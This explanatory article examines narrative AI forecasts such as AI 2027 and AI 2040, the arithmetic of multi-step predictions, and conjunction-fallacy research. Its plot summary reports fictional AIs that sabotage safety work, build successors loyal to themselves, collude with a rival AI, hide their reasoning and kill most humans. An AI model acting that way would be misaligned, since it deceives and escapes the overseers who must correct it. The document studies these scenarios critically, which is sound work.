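# Narrative AI forecasts and their critics: how storytelling affects confidence, plausibility and accuracy

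## What is a narrative AI forecast?

A narrative AI forecast tells the future of artificial intelligence as a story with dated events, which its authors offer as their best guess about what will happen. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo used to be a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and now leads the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that published the story on 3 April 2025. Alexander is a widely read blogger, and Lifland is a competitive forecaster. The story reached readers well outside AI research, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

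### The story

The plot follows OpenBrain, an American company a few months ahead of its rivals, and its Chinese competitor DeepCent, both fictional. In 2025 OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026 a system named Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50 percent faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and a month later China steals its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Agent-3 arrives in March and takes over the coding, with 200,000 copies running at once. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its training gave it goals other than the ones OpenBrain intended. The company's safety researchers gather evidence that it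 may be sabotaging their work, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 wins the trust of OpenBrain and the government and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030, an AI the two designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and trains a new line of systems, beginning with one whose reasoning people can read in plain English. The United States still reaches superintelligence (AI much better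 than the best human at every cognitive task) in April 2028. Humans stay in control, but only a committee of some ten to twenty executives and officials holds that power.

### How the authors made it

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting from the present day and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They say they scrapped the draft and started over many times, without aiming for any particular ending. This process produced the race ending. They added the slowdown branch afterwards because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

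For 2025 and 2026, the team relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Trends are a poorer guide from 2027 on, when AI in the story speeds up its own development. While writing that part, the team paused at intervals to run tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments, companies or AIs to see how a situation might unfold. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, eight to fourteen people play for four hours, starting in April 2027, when an American company has just automated coding and China has stolen the model. The team chose that month because it is the last one in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". In one game, the players had their AIs build reliable lie detectors for humans. Leaders could then check each other's good faith over a treaty, and a president could test his own staff for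 loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had thought of this before. The published text covers the idea in a footnote.

The foreword mentions about 25 such exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. These counts are rough, since the About page gives "more than a dozen" exercises and "hundreds" of reviewers. Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, the goals AIs might have, and security. Kokotajlo estimates that the whole project took five people more than half a year of full-time work.

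Alexander joined towards the end and rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. His co-authors credit him with "the fun parts of the story", and in *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, he takes no credit for the forecast itself. This matters for any argument about the effect of storytelling, because his co-authors had already settled what happens and their beliefs about AI did not depend on the vividness he added.

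A structural claim is a claim about causes on which the forecast's conclusion depends, such as the claim that AI will speed up AI research. An illustrative detail is an event that could be replaced with another without changing the conclusion. For instance, AI 2027 names a specific kind of Defense Department contract with OpenBrain, but adds in a note that its authors are not at all confident in this detail and picked something "for the sake of concreteness". The technical breakthrough of March 2027, which lets Agent-3 reason in long strings of numbers that humans cannot read, is harder to classify. The particular invention is illustrative, because AI 2027 says that another technique could play the same part. But the loss of readable reasoning is structural, because AI 2027 also says that if the AIs that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice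 misalignment much more easily and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

### Fiction, scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a course of future events, whether or not anyone thinks it likely. A narrative forecast is one kind of scenario, and readers easily mistake it for fiction, an exploratory scenario or a probability forecast.

Fiction writers don't claim that the events they describe will happen. In an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo distinguishes forecasts from fiction by their purpose. He says most fiction is meant to entertain or to prove a point, and is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. His team did research and tried to guess what would actually happen. He had seen both approaches at an early workshop of AI Impacts,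 a small think tank, where participants wrote short pieces about the future. Some wrote timelines with dated events, while others described a day in the life of an invented character.

This test is hard to apply because readers cannot see an author's purpose. *AI 2027* reads like a good story after Alexander's rewriting, and the outward signs that it is a forecast are its dates and figures, such as the prediction that AI agents would score 65 percent on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025. The slowdown ending also fits the test less well than the race ending, because the authors wanted it to end well. They say in the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* that this made it harder to write. It is a best guess about how humans might keep control, if they do.

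An exploratory scenario describes a possible future that planners use to prepare for surprises, without claiming it is the most likely one. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from GO-Science, the British government's science office, contains five contrasting scenarios. GO-Science chose the six uncertainties it judged most influential for the future of AI and combined them in different ways to create the scenarios, so that officials can test a policy against each one.

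This is the older use of scenarios. Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024) traces the word "scenario" to Leo Rosten, a screenwriter who also worked for RAND, the American research organisation that studied nuclear strategy during the Cold War. In Hollywood a scenario was the outline of a proposed film. The method is usually credited, as in SRI's *Scenario planning*, to Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who thought through how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* notes that he did not believe anyone could predict the future, only that people could plan for it better. *The Use of Scenarios*, on the website of the Hudson Institute, which Kahn later directed, calls plausibility a great virtue in a scenario but advises planners not to limit themselves to the most probable situations.

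The oil company Shell began experimenting with scenarios in 1965, according to Kupers in *The Essence of Scenarios*, and became known for them through a set from 1973, the year of the first oil shock. Shell (2013) credits that set with billions of dollars in gains from refineries that it sold or decided not to replace, though a company's history of its own planning department is not strong evidence. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) explains that scenarios are not predictions, and that Shell took them up instead of looking for better forecasters on the grounds that forecasts fail when the world changes in a major way.

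A narrative forecast takes the same form as the planners' scenarios, but it also claims to predict what will happen, which the planners declined to do. "Our goal is predictive accuracy", Kokotajlo and colleagues write in their foreword. They also defend their work as a planner would, by comparing it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. The same text can be used for both prediction and planning, but each use calls for a different test. An exploratory scenario can be useful even if it never comes true, whereas a narrative forecast that ends up far from events has failed as a forecast, whatever else its readers got out of it. A "best guess" can still be improbable, and in the interview Kokotajlo calls the probability of this exact course of events "extremely small".

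A probability forecast attaches numbers to a defined event without telling a story. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. In April 2025, Lifland's median year, taking everything into account, was 2030, meaning that he thought the event as likely as not to have happened by then. His 80 percent interval ran from 2026 to after 2050. A story has to give the event a single date, which in *AI 2027* is March 2027.

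### Three terms from the forecasts

A *superhuman coder* is an AI that does an AI company's coding work far faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. By Lifland and Jurkovic's figures, the company could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The tasks include building experiments but not deciding which ones are worth doing, so a company with a superhuman coder might still need people for that.

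An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds, on average, at 80 percent of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the AI may need much less time. In early 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes.

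*Takeoff* is the period in which AI that automates AI research drives rapid further progress. In the race ending of AI 2027, it starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027, continues with a superhuman AI researcher in August and reaches superintelligence in December. AI 2027 dates these steps by estimating how long each would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortening the estimate to allow for help from AI. It expresses that help as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI; at 50, it makes about a year's progress in a week. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which AI 2027 assumes account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which the AIs in the story do not speed up in the same way.

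### AI 2040 and the disputes over the method

On 9 July 2026 much the same team, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the meantime all AI research is public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The scenario is called "Plan A" because the team presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", Kokotajlo told Axios, even to an audience that will probably not listen.

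The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a policy proposal written as a story, but it also contains predictions. One reason it gives for using a story is what it calls scenario scrutiny, the idea that anyone who tries to write a detailed and plausible account of a policy succeeding will run into the policy's weak points. *AI 2040* says in its foreword that it does not predict that governments will adopt the plan, but that the effects it depicts after they adopt it are predictions. The absence of such a treaty in 2029 would therefore not make it a failed forecast, but its claims about what a treaty would bring about are open to the same criticism as anything in *AI 2027*.

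Much of the argument over these scenarios concerns confidence. According to jasmi.news, the critics Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang think *AI 2027* makes doom seem inevitable, partly through its authors' credentials, and the blogger titotal, who found errors in the timeline model, argues that the work gives a dangerous illusion of certainty. Critics and defenders also disagree about which technical objections matter. Defenders complain that critics attack illustrative details without refuting the structural claims. Some critics answer that one bad premise is enough to discredit a scenario. The newsletter Faster, Please!, for example, proposes that readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if one key premise is plainly absurd, and applies this rule to *AI 2040*.

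The remaining dispute is whether writing such stories is worth the effort. Kokotajlo says he learned from it. While writing an earlier, unpublished scenario, he realised that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have an interest in calling for safety rules. He adds that dated stories let two people find where their expectations first differ and later check who was right. His team offered prizes for rival scenarios and received about fifteen entries, most of them poor.

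## How probable is a story with many steps?

Adding an event to a story can never make the whole story more probable. This follows from the conjunction rule of probability, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), which holds because every case in which both A and B happen is also a case in which A happens. Yet people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

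The chain rule shows how far the probability falls. It rests on conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The statistician Tselil Schramm, in *Common mistakes in conditional logic*, gives the standard definition, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), where the upright bar means "given". Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the probability of two events together, and repeating the step covers any number of events:

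P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. A forecaster can multiply the unconditional probabilities only if the steps are independent, meaning that the earlier ones don't change the probability of the later ones.

### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the best-known use of this arithmetic against *AI 2027* in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He calls the story "a house of improbable longshots", including making AI agents reliable, inventing a new way for AIs to reason, a specific set of political choices, specific motives in the machines, and humans not fighting back. To show the effect of multiplying the odds, he supposes that the story needs eight such longshots, gives each a 5 percent chance, which he considers generous,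 and treats them as independent for simplicity. The result is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concludes that the chance of the story's race ending, in which tame human-like creatures have replaced humanity by 2035, is "indistinguishable from zero".

The multiplication is correct, but Marcus picked the 5 percent for illustration and didn't derive it from evidence about any particular step. The answer depends heavily on that choice.

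| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

If each step has about a 75 percent chance, the whole story has about a 10 percent chance. Someone who finds every step of *AI 2027* fairly likely can therefore give the whole story a probability worth worrying about. But even at 90 percent per step, the story probably won't all come true, so Marcus is right that a reader shouldn't expect all of it to happen.

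### Steps that share a cause

Assuming independence distorts the result even more than the 5 percent does. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence all come from the same process, the automation of AI research. If the coder arrives, the researcher becomes more likely, partly because the coder helps to build it and partly because current methods would have worked better than sceptics expected.

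An example shows the effect while keeping Marcus's 5 percent for each step. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of the eight steps has a 90 percent chance, and if it isn't, each has a chance of about half a percent. Each step alone still has a probability of 5 percent, but all eight together have a probability of about 2.2 percent, more than 500 million times Marcus's figure. If the steps always happened together or not at all, the figure would be the full 5 percent. So if we know only that each step has a 5 percent chance, we can conclude that the story's probability is at most 5 percent, but not how far below that it is.

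Not every step shares this cause. Who will be president, for example, has little to do with how fast companies can automate research. An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the chance that AI will be doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They expect the risk of both regulation and war to rise as such AI gets closer, because governments would want to protect jobs and rival powers would fear for their position. The same could happen in *AI 2027*, where every advance by OpenBrain gives the US and Chinese governments another reason to intervene.

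### One path and the outcome it illustrates

Even a correct product gives the probability of only one path. Suppose ten routes lead to the same outcome, no two of them can both happen, and each has a probability of 3 percent. A story about any one route has a 97 percent chance of being wrong, but the outcome has a probability of 30 percent. The probabilities can be added only because the routes exclude each other. If the routes were independent, the outcome's probability would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent, and if all ten always happened together, it would be 3 percent.

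Kokotajlo accepts this arithmetic. He told jasmi.news that his exact scenario is extremely unlikely, that every added claim makes a story less likely, and that the future is a branching tree on which *AI 2027* follows one branch. In that story JD Vance wins the 2028 election, though Kokotajlo says his team doesn't feel confident that Vance will even run. The story's conclusion doesn't depend on Vance winning, so a forecaster finds its probability by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it, whoever wins. *Burdensome details*, a short entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, says that details about which a forecaster makes no claim "can be summed over". This works for illustrative details such as Vance's win, but not for structural claims, which have to hold on most of the paths that lead to the outcome.

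Kokotajlo does expect events to broadly resemble the story. This is a much weaker claim than the story, and the tiny probability he gives the exact path isn't evidence against it. But it is hard to test, because he doesn't say in the interview which similarities matter or how likely they are. He would like people to write enough scenarios to fill in more of the tree, and his team was working on two more branches at the time of the interview. Marcus complains that *AI 2027* contains no serious analysis of alternatives, and he is partly right, since its two endings share everything up to the committee's vote.

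Others had already argued for considering many routes. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, observes that most discussion of the danger assumes a single plot, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. In the book chapter that the post introduces, Sotala describes AI risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things going wrong could be enough. An AI might need more or less of an advantage over humans, might gain autonomy in various ways, and might be one of many. These routes can overlap, unlike the ten in the example. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that an AI that has slowly gained power through the economy could later also make a sudden leap in ability. Adding up the probabilities would therefore count some futures twice.

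A single total also hides differences that matter for policy, because a measure that makes one route less likely may make another more likely. The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that some dangers are a reason to restrict access to the best models, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to spread access more widely.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

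Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people should not estimate probabilities by multiplying steps at all. He named the practice the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy" in a 2016 Facebook post. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to about 2 percent overall. Trump had passed four stages by the time of Yudkowsky's post. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74 percent. He went on to win the nomination.

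Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People multiply plain probabilities where they need conditional ones, and even those who know to use conditional ones find it hard to imagine how much their view would change if the early steps happened. They treat a step as necessary when the event could happen without it. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can push an event's probability towards zero by dividing it into more steps. To match the markets, Silver would have needed about 90 and 80 percent for the last two stages, which would have sounded overconfident beforehand.

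The example is weaker than it looks. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable, because Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's more likely mistake was to leave the chances for the last two stages at 50 percent or less even if Trump had already passed the first four.

The post also criticized Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had used a long chain of steps to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He also argued that listing the steps makes a forecaster think each one through and helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. He says businesses use the same method to estimate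 how many people will get through each stage of a process, and do much better than by guessing the final rate directly. But businesses can usually measure each stage using data from past customers, which forecasters can't do for superintelligence because there are no past cases.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the probabilities of ten steps, which range from 16 to 95 percent, to reach an estimate of 0.4 percent for 2043. They acknowledge the objection and admit that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answer that their steps are general enough to cover most routes and that they adjusted each figure for the earlier steps. However, five of the ten steps concern ways progress might be derailed: regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions. Together, these five cut the estimate by 62 percent. A forecaster who judged derailment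 as a single question might well choose a smaller cut.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The most careful test of the objection in the AI debate concerns an estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Carlsmith wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and estimated its probability at about 5 percent. Nate Soares replied for the pessimists at MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that this was much too low. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, also assessed the premises. Carlsmith reports their results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

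| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that plans and understands power, at a feasible cost | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
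| This grows until almost all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **69%** | **0.2%** |

Soares objects that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will give the whole story a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5 percent for three steps and about 1.5 percent for six, and he found it suspicious that Carlsmith's answer fell between the two. He adds that if the first surprising steps of a story come true, whoever listed them was probably right about something deeper, so the later steps should become close to certain.

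Both men also gave figures for a three-premise version of the argument. Soares's estimate rose from 69 to 77 percent. Carlsmith's stayed at about 5 percent, though he warned that he had got used to thinking in six premises, so his figure is a weak test of whether the number of premises matters. Halving the number thus moved their estimates by eight points at most. They remain about 70 points apart because they disagree about AI, above all about how hard it is to make safe and how well people would respond to early disasters.

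The superforecasters' answers are better evidence for Yudkowsky's suspicion. Their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent, but they gave 1 percent when asked directly for the chance that all six hold. Part of this gap may come from using medians, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products.

Carlsmith had listed the main biases of the method in his own report, and noted that his total was a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10 percent. But he also pointed out that an argument with few premises can leave necessary steps unstated. In his answer to Soares, he wrote that some claims are long conjunctions, like a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. For other claims, he suggested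 finding the cause that the steps share and making it a separate premise. In Silver's case, that would mean asking first whether Trump was a really effective campaigner.

The same trick can also push an estimate up. Soares notes that if there are six separate ways to fail, any one of them is enough, and each is guessed at 50 percent, the chance of failure comes to 63 in 64, or 98 percent. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a writer posting as TFD shows that anyone who slightly overestimates each route and lists enough of them can make almost anything look likely. Thirty mutually exclusive routes at 3 percent each add up to 90 percent, but if the true average is 1 percent, the total is only 30 percent. TFD adds that people seldom write out such a sum and instead just call the case disjunctive, so nobody sees the numbers behind it.

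Soares recommends writing down what would have to go right as well as what would have to go wrong. For example, he supposes that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is careful. He gives these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive with one of the three missing. Soares's example therefore treats a helpful condition as a necessary one, a mistake Yudkowsky warned against.

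### Why the likeliest path is too smooth

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review that gives its author's views and not the institute's, explains why writing the story step by step made it "unrealistically smooth". The real world is full of disruptions, such as tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack or the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. Each is unlikely on its own, so a writer who always picks the most likely next event leaves them all out. The reviewer still thinks 2028 is the most likely year for humans to lose control.

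The most likely story can also be untypical. Suppose each of 30 months has an independent 5 percent chance of a major disruption. The chance of no disruption is 0.95³⁰, or 21 percent. The chance of exactly one disruption, in a particular month such as the twelfth, is 1.1 percent. A story with no disruption is therefore 19 times as likely as a story with a single disruption in month twelve, yet at least one disruption happens 79 percent of the time. Adding a disruption in a particular month would make the story more typical but less likely to come true as written.

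The reviewer argues that disruptions are more likely to slow AI down than to speed it up, so leaving them out makes the forecast date too early. A breakthrough in hardware might save some time, but strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could cause a much longer delay. This is one reason a forecaster's most likely year for an event can come well before the median year. The reviewer predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast because some unlikely event had slowed progress, and wished that it had warned of this more prominently.

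### Why the dates tend to slip

Marcus also argues that if any necessary step comes late, everything that depends on it moves back. This point holds up better than his figure of 4 in 100 billion. Suppose a story has eight consecutive steps, each most likely to take three months but averaging five because some overrun badly. A story that uses the most likely durations ends after 24 months, while the average finish is after 40. The gap remains even if the delays share causes, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the steps are independent. A scenario writer who adds up the most likely durations should therefore expect to predict too early a finish, provided that long delays are more common than equally large time savings.

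This reasoning shows the direction of the error but not its size. Marcus says the story is probably too early "by years if not decades", but he would need evidence about how long each step takes to support that estimate. The MIRI reviewer accepts the same logic about disruptions but expects events to run only slightly slower than in the story.

A late date also doesn't refute the structural claims. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2031, *AI 2027* will be wrong about the year, but AI may still speed up AI research as the story describes. But a delay can change the ending. The MIRI reviewer is much more hopeful about superintelligence if it arrives after 2030, and recalls Kokotajlo saying the same on a podcast. On that view, the date is more than an illustrative detail because each year of delay makes the race ending less likely.

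## Does telling a forecast as a story make it seem more likely?

Adding a plausible cause to a forecast can make people judge the outcome more likely, although by the conjunction rule the longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one. Psychologists have found this in students, doctors and professional forecasters. Most of their experiments added a sentence or less, so they are better evidence that a story can mislead than of how much a story as long as *AI 2027* sways its readers.

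### The invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The experimenters also asked the forecasters about oil, and asked 245 students about a flood.

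| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |

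The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high answers. In each case the longer description got the higher estimate, and for Poland it was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the oil effect was smaller because anyone who reads about a huge fall in consumption already thinks of high prices. If so, a story raises estimates most when it supplies a cause readers would not have thought of.

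The two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but the results don't show which group was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have been too impressed by a good story. Or those who read only about the break may have guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland, in which case the story gave the others useful information. Likewise, *AI 2027* may impress some readers too much, but a reader who has never considered that AI might speed up AI research may have good reason to raise their estimate after reading it.

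Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome details* recommends guarding against both errors. Forecasters should be wary whenever they see the word "and", and reduce their estimate substantially, by a factor of at least four in the Polish case. They should also remember that the shorter statement covers a break in relations for any reason, and try to think of possible reasons.

### Why a cause is persuasive

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

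They propose that people judge how well a description fits, then report that judgment as a probability. They call this the representativeness heuristic. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When the experimenters left out her history and called her only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

The extra detail in a forecast usually fits because it explains the outcome. Another experiment tested whether this kind of link matters, using a health survey of men in British Columbia. Fifty-eight percent of participants wrongly thought that Mr F., a man picked at random from the survey, was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age was given to a different, unrelated man instead, the error rate fell to 29 percent, which suggests that much of the effect came from the link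 between age and heart attacks.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. They ranked "killed one of his employees" below "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", even though the first includes killing for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive had the most effect when it explained the act, seemed fairly likely on its own and was not obvious.

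*AI 2027* supplies many causes of this kind. In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 because DeepCent is two months behind. This motive makes the vote easier to understand and believe, but not more probable, since the committee might vote the same way for another reason, such as money or a belief that the evidence against Agent-4 is weak.

Fit also explains why some details make a story less believable. Hardly anyone thought a man bored by music was likely to play jazz as a hobby, even though the first half of the description suited him. One detail that clashes with the rest of a scenario can likewise make readers doubt it.

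Knowing the subject did little to stop people from judging a combination more likely than one of its parts. In one study, doctors ranked the symptoms a patient might have by likelihood, and on average 91 percent of them ranked a common symptom together with a rare one above the rare one alone. Training in statistics helped more, but only when people could compare both options directly. In one such version of the Linda problem, 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. When different groups judged the two descriptions, people with advanced training did no better than beginners.

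Readers of a scenario are in this harder position because they see the detailed version without the plain one beside it. Tversky and Kahneman therefore warn that scenarios can be "highly misleading" as the main tool for judging probabilities. They still think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability.

They also argue that it can be worth accepting a less probable forecast to get a more informative one. A forecast that inflation will be between 3 and 12 percent is more likely to come true than one of 6 to 9 percent, but the narrower forecast may be more useful. This is a good reason to write a detailed scenario, but it isn't evidence that the details are right.

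### The objection about wording

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who became the main critic of this research, argues in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning don't violate probability theory. He says researchers had ignored the difference between the probability of a single case and a relative frequency (how often something happens in a large group). On a strict frequency view, it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one woman is a bank teller.

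Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, add that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary language, including plausible and credible. People normally assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, so someone who has just read Linda's life story will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the story relevant, and a feminist bank teller is a more plausible character than just a bank teller. To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word as they had understood it in the Linda problem. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. Of the 15 students who had broken the conjunction rule, 12 gave no mathematical meaning.

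The researchers then replaced the question about Linda with frequency questions about 200 women like her, such as how many were bank tellers. In two studies, 0 of 20 and 3 of 23 participants broke the rule, compared with 83 to 88 percent in the usual version. When the researchers described the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that one picked at random was a bank teller, 16 of 24 broke it. Part of the difference between the usual and frequency versions arises because the usual version asks people to rank the statements, while the frequency version asks for numbers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate that this accounts for about 30 percentage points of a typical 70-point difference.

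These are large effects, and they make 85 percent a poor estimate of how many people misunderstand probability. But two other results are hard to explain by the meaning of one word. The first comes from a question that did not mention probability. Tversky and Kahneman had offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one also won. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent picked the longer sequence, whose mix of colours was closer to the die's.

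Second, Hertwig and Gigerenzer's participants saw the descriptions side by side, which makes it easier to notice that one group of women includes the other. Kahneman and Tversky had found that the error returned, even when the questions asked for frequencies, if separate groups of participants judged each description. Hertwig replied that some people might read "bank tellers and active feminists" as everyone who is one or the other, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues.

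Kahneman and Hertwig agreed to settle this by running experiments with Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. Hertwig expected the clearer phrase "and are" to remove the conjunction effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 Americans in a preregistered study, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*.

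| Average answer out of 100 | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, with one unrelated question | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, with no other question | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, with five other descriptions to rank first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, with no other question | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The 2001 results partly supported both men. Hertwig's phrase removed the effect when people judged a single description, but not when they had other descriptions to compare it with. Kahneman suspected that people think more analytically about a single item, while a comparison leads them to judge by overall fit. The much larger replication found a moderate effect, about half a standard deviation, with both phrases even without a comparison. The ambiguity of "and" is therefore a weak explanation for the Linda result. Tentori and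 Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, also question a later version of that argument.

However, the replication did not find the effect for a second character, James, the rebellious child of artists. Participants estimated that 18 of 100 men like him were Republicans and about 15 were both Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the conjunction rule. The 2001 experiments had produced mixed results for James. An added detail can thus make a description seem more likely, but it may not do so in every story.

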